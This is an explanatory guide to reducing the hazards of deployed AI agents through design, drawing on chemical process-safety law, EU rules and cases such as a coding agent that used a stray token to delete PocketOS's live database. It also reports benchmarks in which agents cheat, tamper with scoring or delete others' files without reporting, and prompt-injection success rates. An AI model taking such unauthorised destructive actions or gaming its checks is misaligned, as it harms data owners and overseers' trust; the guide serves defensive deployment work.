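This is a reasonable way to approach a decision when nobody knows how effective a measure is, and 60 per cent would be a lot to expect from one additional measure per plant. But the result depends heavily on the $277.57 million, which probably underestimates the harm at stake. According to a footnote, it omits some damages that the agency did not convert into money. If those were as large as the damages it counted, the required reduction would be about 30 per cent.

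Ten years is also too short to measure the average cost of rare disasters. Suppose the 662 plants together have a one in 50 chance each year of an accident that does $20 billion of harm. That adds $400 million to the expected annual damage and lowers the required reduction from 61 to 25 per cent, provided the measures work as well against disasters as against ordinary accidents. Yet a ten-year record would have about an 80 per cent chance of containing no such accident. These figures are only illustrative, but the calculation should include some allowance for disasters, since preventing them is a large part of the case for safer design.

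Much of the damage occurred at a few refineries. Forty-three refineries make high-octane petrol using hydrogen fluoride, which is lethal at 30 parts per million. Six of them account for 89 per cent of the group's accident costs over the decade and, by my arithmetic, roughly two-fifths of all the damage in the break-even calculation. EPA infers that most of the 43 manage the hazard effectively, but the pattern would look much the same if all 43 ran similar risks and six were unlucky.

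A near miss adds little to these totals. Some hydrogen fluoride apparently escaped during a fire at the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery, and EPA credits trained staff with preventing a much worse release by starting the emergency systems quickly. The recorded cost is the cost of the fire, although the risk of a larger release is the main reason to consider replacing hydrogen fluoride.

The agency's two proposals also give figures for past damage that are hard to reconcile. In 2022 it counted more than $153 million of off-site property damage from accidents between 2016 and 2020 at refineries and chemical plants close to one another. In 2026 it counted only $12.92 million from 2014 to 2023 for the 662 plants, a group that should include most of the earlier one. The newer figure may cover only plants still registered in 2023, which would leave out any that closed after a serious accident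 and could explain the difference. If so, the $277.57 million may be too low for the same reason.

Some uncertainties favour the agency's conclusion. If accidents keep declining without the rule, there will be less damage left to prevent, and the required reduction will rise. The cost estimate is also uncertain. In 2022 the agency estimated that individual changes cost from under $1,000 to over $100 million, and said it had little information about the largest. Based on the calculation, I think the 2024 rule would be hard to justify by preventing ordinary accidents alone, but the calculation cannot show whether the rule is worth having as protection against disasters.

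### New hazards and existing plants

EPA also objects that a required change may shift risk to hazards that the analysis did not identify, and may not address the root cause of accidents. The agency concludes that owners are best placed to decide when to change a process. These objections are a good reason to let a plant reject an alternative after studying it, but a weaker reason not to require the study, because that is when an engineer would look for new hazards. Owners also have less reason to count harm to their neighbours, as the comparisons at Institute showed.

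The 2026 proposal would keep the analysis for new processes in all industries, at a cost of $8.8 million a year. Designers would have to consider inherent measures first, then passive, active and procedural ones, and report which they adopted and why they rejected the others. Redesign costs least at that stage, and the reports would supply some of the information missing from the debate. But Reilly (2026), in *EPA targets Biden-era chemical accident prevention regs*, reports that some 1,500 existing plants would no longer have to do the analysis. The state attorneys general reply that most of the danger is in ageing plants.

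An organisation deploying AI agents has the same problem with small numbers, but it can check directly whether a design change has reduced an agent's hazard inventory.

### European rules that put design first

European product law gives design priority without requiring evidence from comparative accident rates. This priority comes from machine safety, where the international standard ISO 12100 sets out a three-step method. The designer first removes hazards or reduces risks through the design itself, for example by making a gap too narrow for a finger to enter. Guards and protective devices come next. Warnings and instructions come last, and instructions may not replace the earlier steps. Because the standard is voluntary, it has no application date, but the current wording of the method dates from the 2010 edition.

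From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation will require manufacturers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as possible, then protect people against the risks that remain, then inform users about what is left. The directive it replaces already required the same order. An agent that handles email is not machinery, but software that decides when a robot arm must stop can be a safety component under the regulation. If such software relies on machine learning and its behaviour can change, an outside body must assess it.

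Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act sets a similar order for AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and then supplies it or puts it into use under their own name. They must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". They must then add controls for the risks that design cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be acceptable. The clause on design mentions technical feasibility but not cost, which makes it stricter on paper than the American rules.

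The provider of an agent that ranks job applicants could remove the agent's ability to send rejections, keep it from searching for applicants' social media accounts, and give it only the applications for the current vacancy. Under Article 9(5), the provider should consider such changes before relying on a filter for biased rankings or on a recruiter to catch mistakes. The recruiter would still be necessary because the Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

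A company that buys this agent is a deployer, and Article 9(5) does not apply to it directly. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, and monitor how it works. But a company that builds the agent for its own use is also a provider, and a company that sets up a general-purpose agent to screen applicants can become a provider.

Article 9(5) does not cover most office and coding agents, because they are not high-risk under the Act. Even for high-risk agents, it concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it would not necessarily cover an agent that deletes its owner's sales records. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need outside safety assessment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them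 to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so providers should check the amended text before relying on the original dates.

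## Step one: list what the agent can reach and remove what the task does not need

Deployers can't remove access they don't know about, so the first step is to write out the agent's full hazard inventory, meaning everything its software and credentials allow it to do, regardless of its instructions. If an agent's job is to answer questions about orders but its login can also issue refunds, refunds belong on the list.

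### Drawing up the inventory

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. Its hazard inventory might look like this.

| What to list | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Data it can read | Names, addresses and orders of 40,000 customers |
| Records it can change | Orders, and also prices, because one database login covers both |
| Money it can spend | Refunds of up to $500 each, from an account holding $2 million |
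| Messages it can send | Email to any address, from the company's own domain |
| Code it can run | Any command on the server that hosts it |
| Credentials within its reach | The refund system's key, and a developer's cloud token in an old settings file |
| Running time | Unlimited |
| Number of copies | Up to ten, making up to 30 refunds a minute between them |

The deployer can fill in most of the first four rows from the agent's list of tools and the permissions attached to each login. The rows on code and credentials require looking at the machine itself. An agent that can run commands can usually read every file that its user account can read, and developers often leave keys in settings files and abandoned projects. The deployer can log in with the agent's account, search for credentials and find out what each one permits. A credential may open another system that holds more credentials,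 so the deployer has to keep searching until no new ones turn up.

Extensions need checking too. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, warn that extensions to Pi, an open-source program for running agents, have all the system permissions of the user who runs them. An extension installed to format reports could therefore read that user's keys.

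Much of the refund agent's access can be removed immediately. It does not need to change prices or hold a developer's token, and it needs to email only customers who have asked for a refund.

### A credential nobody meant to give

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. According to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its task concerned the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. A single request to Railway, which hosted the database, deleted the data and the backups stored with it. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the deletion took nine seconds.

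The agent had found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage custom web domains. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the team did not know the token could also delete live data.

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, largely agrees. The token was long-lived and covered everything in the customer's account, the broadest access Railway offered. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. In *Empty Pockets*, a writer for The Daily WTF tried creating a project token and found no option to restrict it.

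These two accounts may be compatible. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are restricted in where they work, but apparently not in what they can do there. A token for the project containing the live database would probably still have let the agent delete that database. A token for the staging environment would have prevented this, but it might not have worked for managing the live site's domains. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains.

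TechSpot criticises PocketOS for using the agent on live systems instead of keeping it in a test environment. This fairly describes the agent's access, although its task was a test task. An inventory based on the task would have listed one staging environment, but the agent could reach everything in the Railway account.

Railway later recovered the data. Until then, PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old, according to The Daily WTF. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions requested directly by software took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to those requests.

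### Maximum credible loss

An inventory becomes more useful with a number attached. The maximum credible loss is the worst loss an agent could cause with its access before anyone could stop it:

maximum credible loss = rate of action × time until someone can stop it × loss per action, up to the total within reach

A chemical leak follows the same pattern. If a pipe leaks 50 kilograms a minute and workers need 20 minutes to close the valve, 1,000 kilograms escape. If the tank holds only 600 kilograms, at most 600 can escape, however long the workers take. Bayer lowered this upper limit at Institute by storing less methyl isocyanate.

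The refund agent can make 30 payments of up to $500 each per minute. If the company needs 20 minutes to stop it, the maximum credible loss is 30 × 20 × $500 = $300,000. The table shows how this figure changes when one arrangement around the agent changes and the others stay the same.

| Situation | Calculation | Maximum credible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff stop it after 20 minutes | 30 × 20 × $500 | $300,000 |
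| Nobody notices for eight hours overnight | 30 × 480 × $500 = $7.2 million, but the account holds $2 million | $2 million |
| An alarm cuts the response to five minutes | 30 × 5 × $500 | $75,000 |
| The refund system limits payments to $100 | 30 × 20 × $100 | $60,000 |
| The account holds only $50,000 | $300,000, but the account holds $50,000 | $50,000 |

The small account is more dependable than the alarm, although they look similar in the table. The alarm helps only if it works and somebody responds, whereas the small account limits the loss to $50,000 even if nobody notices until morning, provided the bank does not top it up automatically. However, a product recall might empty the account by noon, and customers would then have to wait for someone to add money.

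The time in the formula has to cover noticing the problem, deciding to act and making the stop take effect. Cancelling a credential may take only a few seconds, but finding someone allowed to cancel it can take much longer. Payments the agent has already queued may still go out after the credential is cancelled.

The rate and the loss per action should also be the highest that the access allows. If the average refund is $40 but the limit is $500, the figure should be $500. "Credible" excludes losses that the agent's access makes impossible, such as spending more than the account holds. It still includes losses from actions that the model is unlikely to take, because good model behavior reduces the risk but not the hazard.

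Software copies data so quickly that the number of records an agent can reach is often the only limit that matters. If the refund agent can look up 100 customers at a time and make 60 lookups a minute, it can read all 40,000 records in under seven minutes. Giving the agent access to fewer records would protect more data than responding faster, which would rarely save much.

At PocketOS the loss per action was so large that the other terms hardly mattered. One request deleted everything the company lost, and a human supervisor could not have intervened within nine seconds. Only a change made beforehand would have helped: a token that could not reach the live database, or a deletion command that did not act immediately.

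### The Binance theft

In October 2026 attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of its own AI tools. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's report. In June an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance detected it, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets. In September they posed as an employer and persuaded a second engineer to download a coding test containing malware.

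On 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. On 29 October they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers out of Binance's wallets. Within four minutes they had taken 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets. They then took bitcoin and other currencies. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that money was still leaving nearly four hours after the first theft.

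That is an average of about $26 million a minute. Stopping the attackers an hour earlier might have saved a lot of money, but even a response within four minutes would have been too late for the XRP. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion had been traced and frozen or intercepted. A deployer should not subtract such recoveries from the maximum credible loss, because they depend on what the thieves do next and on help from other companies.

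People disagree about how much AI had to do with the theft. Landymore (2026) blames "vibe coding", having an AI write software from plain-language requests, in the headline *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. The evidence is that the first engineer was trying to install a popular AI coding tool when a malicious advertisement led to the tampered download. But the download was a fake copy of Homebrew, an ordinary program for installing software, and the engineer could have encountered it while looking for almost any developer tool. Binance had also replaced the engineer's computer months before the theft.

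Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, takes nearly the opposite view. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal says the only new element in the attack was the use of Binance's own AI tool. The other steps were a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and "an over-broad deployment permission", none of which needed a model. Segal has a commercial interest in how companies understand such attacks, because Cybore sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls. However, this list of steps fits Binance's account well.

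How much the tool mattered depends on whether the attackers could have reached the two developers' systems without it. If the tool had access to those systems that the second engineer lacked, anyone who controlled that engineer's computer gained that access too, and reducing it might have stopped the attack. If the engineer's login could already reach them, the tool may only have saved the attackers some time. Binance has since rebuilt the tool, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool to Steal $6.3* (2026), but this is weak evidence that it had extra access, because a company would probably rebuild anything attackers had used.

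In either case, the tool helped the attackers get in, but how much they could take depended on what they could make the signing service do with the stolen credentials and how much money was in the wallets it served. An exchange needs some money in wallets connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw it. Holding less there would have reduced the loss whichever route the attackers used, although customers making large withdrawals might have had to wait.

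The theft is a reason to include the agent's users in the inventory. When an internal tool acts with its own permissions, every employee who can give it instructions can effectively use those permissions, and so can anyone who takes over one of their computers.

### Testing whether a hazard is really gone

Many measures that people describe as removing access only control it. A useful test is whether the harm could still happen if every check failed. This is a practical version of Hendershot's criterion that nobody can defeat an inherently safer design without changing the process.

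Not issuing a credential is an inherently safer design. If the refund agent has no key to the payroll system and can't get one, no mistaken approval or malicious email can let it change salaries. This still relies on the payroll system requiring a key, but if that requirement failed, everyone on the network could change salaries, not just the agent. Cutting the network connection between the agent and the payroll system would remove even that dependence.

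A permission rule fails the test. Suppose the agent can log in to the payroll system, but a rule there blocks its requests to change salaries. An administrator could restore the hazard by editing the rule by mistake, without changing the agent. The rule is still a good safeguard because it runs outside the agent and applies regardless of what the model writes.

A prompt telling the agent not to change salaries fails much worse. Du and colleagues write that such instructions are not enforceable boundaries because the model may misinterpret or misapply them. An instruction can make a harmful action less likely, but it should not change the hazard inventory.

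Giving the agent a copy of the data prevents some harms but not others. An agent that works on last night's copy of the customer database can't damage the original, even if it deletes every row of the copy. It can still disclose everything in the copy, and the company now has two databases to protect, so the copy shifts some risk from damage to disclosure. Leaving out the columns the agent doesn't need reduces the risk of disclosure. A read-only login to the original database differs from a copy because it relies on a permission rule to prevent damage.

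The same test applies to the $500 refund limit. If the limit failed, a single refund could empty the account. A cautious deployer might therefore calculate the maximum credible loss both with the limits working and without them. For the refund agent, these losses are $300,000 and $2 million. The difference shows how much the company relies on its limits.

### Read-only access to scientific instruments

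Du and colleagues give unusually detailed advice on removing access from agents that operate physical equipment. They draw on work at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray laboratory near Chicago where agents help to run experiments and analyse the results. A wrong command could damage an instrument or create a safety hazard, so they recommend treating an agent as a "fallible operator".

The laboratory controls its equipment through software called EPICS. Each reading or setting, such as a sample's temperature or a motor's position, has a name. An agent can read the motor's position and move the motor by writing a new value. An agent with an ordinary connection might be able to write to many settings unrelated to its experiment.

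Du and colleagues propose a separate gateway for agents, a program that sits between the agent's computer and the control system. The gateway passes on requests only for values on a list. The agent can read all of those values but change only the ones its work requires it to. For example, an agent that centres a sample under the beam might be able to read several dozen values and change the positions of two motors. The gateway would block a request to open a shutter. It can also record the agent's requests and limit their rate.

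The main advantage of restricting access at the gateway is that the restriction does not depend on the agent's own software. Checks inside a tool apply only to requests that pass through that tool. An agent that writes its own code might bypass the tool by opening a direct connection, but that connection would still have to go through the gateway. Du and colleagues therefore consider the gateway the most robust place to separate reading from writing, with checks in the tools as a second layer.

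A read-only gateway is a well-placed permission rule, but someone could still configure it wrongly, so it does not count as removal under the test above. It also protects the instruments only if the agent's computer has no other route to the control system. To pass the test, a laboratory could send the agent a one-way feed of readings and give it no connection that can carry commands. This would suit an agent that only analyses results, but an agent that has to move a motor needs some way to send commands. For that agent, the gateway does not limit how far or how fast the permitted motor moves. Du and colleagues want those limits in the equipment's own control software where possible.

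They apply the same approach to the computer the agent runs on. The agent should have its own account without administrator rights, and its code should run in an environment that contains only the files it needs. It should be able to read the experiment's data but not change them, and write only to designated folders for temporary files and results. It should connect only to approved services. Credentials should stay inside the service that uses them, so that the agent can request an action without seeing the key. This would have prevented PocketOS's agent from reading the token it used.

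### What each removal costs

Each of these restrictions makes an agent less useful in some way, and the cost varies a great deal with the job.

Narrow tools usually hinder routine work very little. Du and colleagues suggest giving an agent one tool that takes an image at a chosen location, instead of separate commands for the motors, shutter and detector. With fewer options to choose between, the agent has fewer ways to go wrong and often performs better. The disadvantage is that there may be no tool for an unexpected problem, such as a motor sticking halfway. They would therefore keep direct access to devices as an "escape hatch" for diagnosis and setup. A sensible arrangement is to give that access to a person, or to the agent for a single supervised session, to keep it out of the agent's normal inventory.

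An agent with a fixed set of tools can still do harm. If one of the tools can delete a project, the agent can call it on the wrong project. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's new connection for agents has a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue", but this claim is too strong.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from forgotten and stolen keys. AWS's *Design principles*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials that last for one session. If PocketOS's domain token had expired an hour after it was created, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it. But short lifetimes do little against an attacker who still controls the machine. Even if Binance's credentials had lasted only an hour, attackers who controlled the developers' computers for nine days could probably have obtained new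 ones. Long jobs also fail partway through unless a service renews their credentials, and that service becomes a target for attackers.

Removing internet access prevents an agent from directly sending data to strangers or reading malicious web pages. It also prevents the agent from looking up documentation or installing software, which can be a serious loss for a coding agent but hardly affects the refund agent. Most agents still need some outside connection, because they depend on a model that another company runs. The computers that control the instruments at the Advanced Photon Source are usually on an isolated private network, so agents there need a model that the laboratory runs or provides, which limits the choice of models. When an agent at one instrument needs a supercomputer to analyse images, a small program on another computer sends the request and returns the results through shared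 storage, so the agent can use the supercomputer without general internet access.

Giving an agent fewer records can make it miss things. A refund agent that sees only the current order can't tell that the same customer has claimed six refunds this month. One solution is to count the refunds separately and give the agent only the total. Du and colleagues describe a similar compromise in an agent that picks out regions of a sample to scan. Each step receives a short record of the experiment, including its aims, the current settings and the last ten events, instead of the full conversation. They adopted it to manage information, not for security, but it has the same drawback. If the record omits a constraint that a scientist mentioned earlier, later steps won't take it into account.

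Finally, the deployer can end the agent's session when the task ends. This limits running time and stops malicious text from one task affecting the next, as long as the agent keeps no memory between sessions. But the agent also loses useful information, so a customer who writes back the next day may have to explain the problem again. A short summary can carry over the important facts, but someone has to decide what goes into it, and a malicious instruction could get into it.

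The problems caused by removing access are hard to predict but fairly easy to measure. The shop could run 200 past refund requests through the agent with its access reduced, using a test copy of the refund system. If 194 succeed, the shop can pass the other 3 per cent to an employee instead of restoring the access for every request. If 80 fail, the restriction is probably too tight, and staff will be tempted to get around it by lending the agent their own logins, much as the operators at Institute bypassed an interlock that made their work difficult.

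### Signs of excess access

An agent's access tends to grow after the first inventory, because people notice immediately when it lacks a permission but may never notice when it has one it doesn't need. Several signs can reveal this excess access before an accident does.

The most obvious sign that a task doesn't need a permission is that the agent never uses it. Most large systems can record which permissions a login has used, so the deployer can compare that record with the full list of permissions the login has. The record has to cover a long enough period, since an agent that needs a permission once every 90 days has about a two in three chance of not using it in any given 30 days. When the record is unclear, the deployer can suspend the permission and see whether anything breaks, preferably when a failure would do little harm.

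Shared credentials are another warning sign. If five agents use one login, it must have every permission that any of them needs, so each agent may be able to reach more than its own task requires. The records can't show which agent took an action, so an investigation takes longer. Cancelling the login stops all five agents, so staff may hesitate to do it in an emergency, which delays stopping the agent at fault. An agent that uses an employee's login has the same problems, and its actions appear in the records under that person's name.

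A deployer should also be concerned about any credential whose purpose nobody can explain, or whose holders know what they use it for but not what else it permits. PocketOS's team knew what their token was for, but learned what else it permitted only when the agent used it. Live credentials on a test machine are also a concern, as is an inventory older than the agent's newest tool. AWS recommends building single-purpose agents with a declared scope, partly because they are easier to evaluate. An agent that gains a new duty every few months becomes harder to assess, since each permission has some plausible use and it is hard to tell which ones the agent doesn't need.

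## Step two: replace the agent or a tool with something less dangerous

The refund agent does need enough access to look up orders, pay refunds and email the customers who asked for them. But the shop may not need an agent to do all this. A system with less freedom can do many jobs just as well and gives outsiders fewer ways to misuse it.

### Substitutes for an agent

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much the model decides. At the lowest level, a program only displays the text the model writes. At the next, the model chooses between paths a programmer wrote in advance. Above that, it decides how to use a tool, and a multi-step agent also decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code.

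The table applies five substitutes to the refund agent, starting with the one that removes the most autonomy.

| Substitute | What becomes safer | What hazard remains | What work it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary script | Nothing a customer writes can change what the system does | A faulty rule can pay out wrongly on every request | Requests that someone has to read and interpret |
| Fixed workflow with a model at some steps | Injected text can affect one step, but not which steps follow | Wrong answers at the model's steps | Requests that need a step nobody planned |
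| Assistant that only reads and proposes | It can't pay or change anything itself | It can disclose what it reads or mislead staff | Refunds at night, or faster than staff can pay them |
| Agent with a narrower tool | The agent loses every other use of the old tool | Misuse of the new tool | Problems the tool's designer did not foresee |
| Different model | Harm may become less likely, or more likely | Everything, because the access is the same | Depends on the model |

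A refund script might pay if the warehouse has scanned the returned item, the order is less than 30 days old and the amount matches the price paid. The script still needs the refund system's key, so if it issued refunds as fast as the agent did, a bug could cost $300,000 before staff stopped it. The shop could have an agent write the script on a computer with no live credentials, then test it on old requests. That way, the shop would rely on the agent only when people have time to check its work.

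In a workflow, the model might read each email and pick one of five reasons for the refund, such as "arrived damaged". Ordinary code would then check that the order belongs to the sender and hasn't already been refunded, and pay if the reason qualifies. An email with hidden instructions could make the model pick the wrong reason, but the shop would lose at most the price of that order, not $300,000. This protection depends on the model having only five possible answers. If the model also writes the reply to the customer, hidden instructions could put a fraudulent link in an email from the shop's domain.

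An assistant that only proposes refunds is safer than an agent that issues them after approval, because the assistant has no credentials for the refund system and an employee makes each payment with their own login. Much of the benefit disappears if employees copy whatever the assistant suggests without checking the order.

A narrower tool is most valuable when it replaces the ability to run code. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers control which code an agent can use at every level except the highest, where the agent can create security breaches that nobody foresaw. The refund agent could run any command on its server. If it needed this ability only to track parcels, the shop could replace the ability with a tool that takes a tracking number and returns a delivery date. The refund agent could then no longer do what PocketOS's agent did, which was to search old files and find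 credentials.

### Choosing by how predictable the steps are

The more predictable a task's steps are, the less autonomy the system needs. Steps are predictable if someone could write them down before seeing the case. The shop can check this by noting what staff did with each of 200 past requests.

If nearly every request followed the same steps and took its information from fixed fields, such as an order number, a script is enough. If the steps were the same but one required understanding an email or a photograph, a workflow with a model at that step should work. If each step depended on what the previous one revealed, a fixed sequence won't work. The shop should then use an assistant if staff can carry out its proposals quickly enough, and an agent with narrow tools if they can't.

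The acceptable number of exceptions depends on how long each one takes to handle. Suppose the shop receives 600 requests a day and an employee needs five minutes for each one that the workflow can't handle. If the workflow handles 92 per cent, the other 48 requests take four hours. If it handles only 60 per cent, the other 240 take 20 hours, so the shop probably needs something more flexible.

Long tasks are much less predictable than their individual steps. If each step independently goes as planned 95 per cent of the time, a three-step task goes entirely as planned 86 per cent of the time, but a ten-step task does so only 60 per cent of the time. This is one reason a workflow that suits refunds may not suit a software project.

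The shop can also apply the rule to each request separately, sending routine ones through the workflow and unusual ones to an agent. The agent then handles far fewer requests, but a fraudster can still reach it by writing an unusual email. Its access and spending limits should therefore be as strict as if it handled every request.

### Changing the model

Switching to a cheaper or weaker model may not reduce the hazard. A benchmark in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents based on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 per cent (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

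Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0 per cent of runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash is one of Google's faster, cheaper models, but it also belongs to an older generation than Neon, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of price. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1 per cent of runs, almost as rarely as Astra. A low price therefore doesn't show whether a model is safe, and a deployer needs results for the exact model it plans to use.

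Cheating in these tests includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. At a company, this kind of cheating would mean losing data.

Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. The score is an average across scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 per cent. Such a score could reflect a little cheating in many kinds of task or a lot in one, so a deployer should check the results for the environments closest to its own.

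The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the order of the best models may be partly due to chance. The difference between Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash is very unlikely to be. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios are realistic. The company pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

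A low cheating rate in tests may not hold in a different deployment. For example, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents that rarely cheat alone usually cheat after seeing a teammate do it. Testers can also miss cheating. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in its own evaluation records, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

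A more capable model is not automatically safer. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that even if the rate of cheating stays the same, more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more harm.

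Choosing a model with a good record is worthwhile, but the refund agent's maximum credible loss is $300,000 whether it runs on Astra or Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### How a substitute can shift risk

Like the alternative processes considered at Institute, substitutes for an agent usually have drawbacks of their own.

A company that does not want to send customer data to an outside AI provider could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. This removes one way the data could leak but may make another, prompt injection, more likely. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open-weight models did much worse than closed ones in Gray Swan's prompt injection tests. The chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed was 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7 per cent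 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 2.3 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, the best closed models.

A deployer could switch to a Gemini 4 model for its resistance to injected instructions, but Faisal gives cheating rates of 8.0 to 19.5 per cent for these models, at least ten times Astra's. An agent that reads email from strangers probably needs resistance to injection more than one that works only on internal files, where a tendency to cheat may matter more.

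Substitution can also move work back to people who are tired or in a hurry. Mitchell and colleagues note that mood, hunger and lack of sleep make people inconsistent but do not affect agents. They add that models can treat similar cases differently for other reasons. The researchers know of no rigorous research on how consistent agents are. Agents may therefore have an advantage in routine work, but a company would have to measure it.

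Working slowly does give people one safety advantage. An employee who takes two minutes to pay a refund can pay at most ten in the 20 minutes the shop needs to notice a problem. The maximum credible loss is then 10 × $500 = $5,000 per employee, compared with $300,000 for the agent.

People can still be the worse choice if they make more small mistakes than the agent. Suppose hurried staff wrongly pay one refund request in 50 and the agent wrongly pays one in 500. With 600 requests a day averaging $40, staff lose 12 × $40 = $480 a day and the agent loses about $48, a difference of roughly $158,000 a year. On these invented figures, even before counting wages, using staff would save money only if the agent would otherwise cause a $300,000 loss more than about once every two years. If the account held only $50,000, the agent would have to empty it more than three times a year for staff to be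 cheaper. The shop would probably do better to keep the agent and give it access to less money.

A shop that gives the work back to people should first calculate how many hours it will take. At two minutes each, 600 refunds take 20 hours, which would keep three employees busy for most of a day. If one employee has to do them all in eight hours, each refund gets 48 seconds, which may not be enough time to open the order and compare it with the email.

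### Whether to replace agents altogether

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, want to replace agents much more widely. They argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, and prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. They reviewed agent products and research, and considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, accuracy and efficiency. They conclude that risks to people increase as people give up control, and they see no clear benefit in giving it up completely.

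In 1980, American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The example supports keeping people in charge of such decisions, but it also shows that they need other evidence to check. An employee who reads only an agent's summary doesn't have any.

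Mitchell and colleagues' review is evidence that risk rises with autonomy, but it doesn't show by how much because it contains no accident rates. It also defines full autonomy in two ways. In the text, a fully autonomous agent can write and run code beyond the constraints people have set, but in the ranking of systems it only has to write and run new code. A coding agent on a sealed temporary computer is therefore fully autonomous under the ranking but not under the text. The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is hard to accept if it covers every agent that writes and runs code, since programmers use coding agents to do that. The argument is much stronger against agents that can override their limits.

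Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, address the larger danger that people could permanently lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. They divide agency into three parts (intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and the pursuit of goals) and argue that it is dangerous only when all three are present. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence, greatly limit the ability to act, and have no goals.

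The system would have two parts. One would generate theories to explain what people have observed and assign each theory a probability. The other would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. A chemist might ask whether a compound will dissolve in water and receive a probability of 0.9. Each question has only one correct probability given the theories, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the world. Bengio and colleagues accept that a real system would only approximate this, and much of their research plan concerns the resulting errors.

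A prediction can also influence events without anyone intending it, as when a forecast changes how people vote. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if it did not exist or had no influence.

In process safety terms, using the Scientist AI to answer a researcher's questions is a substitution. Bengio and colleagues also want to use it to estimate whether an agent's next action would do harm, and to block the action if the probability is too high. That would be an active safeguard, because the agent would still be there and still have its access. The Scientist AI is a research plan, so a company can't yet choose one for its refunds. The nearest available substitute is an ordinary model that only answers questions. Bengio and colleagues would trust it less, because a model trained to imitate human writing may also pick up human goals and habits of deception.

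In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen objected to the general idea of replacing agents. Branwen used "tool AI" for a system that provides information and leaves every action to people. The essay argues that agents will displace such tools for two reasons. Agents can act without waiting for a person, which gives their owners an economic advantage. They will also become better at answering questions, because choosing what to look up, which experiment to run and how long to think are all actions. An agent investigating a slow website can run a test and use the result to choose the next one, whereas a tool has only the information someone thought to give it.

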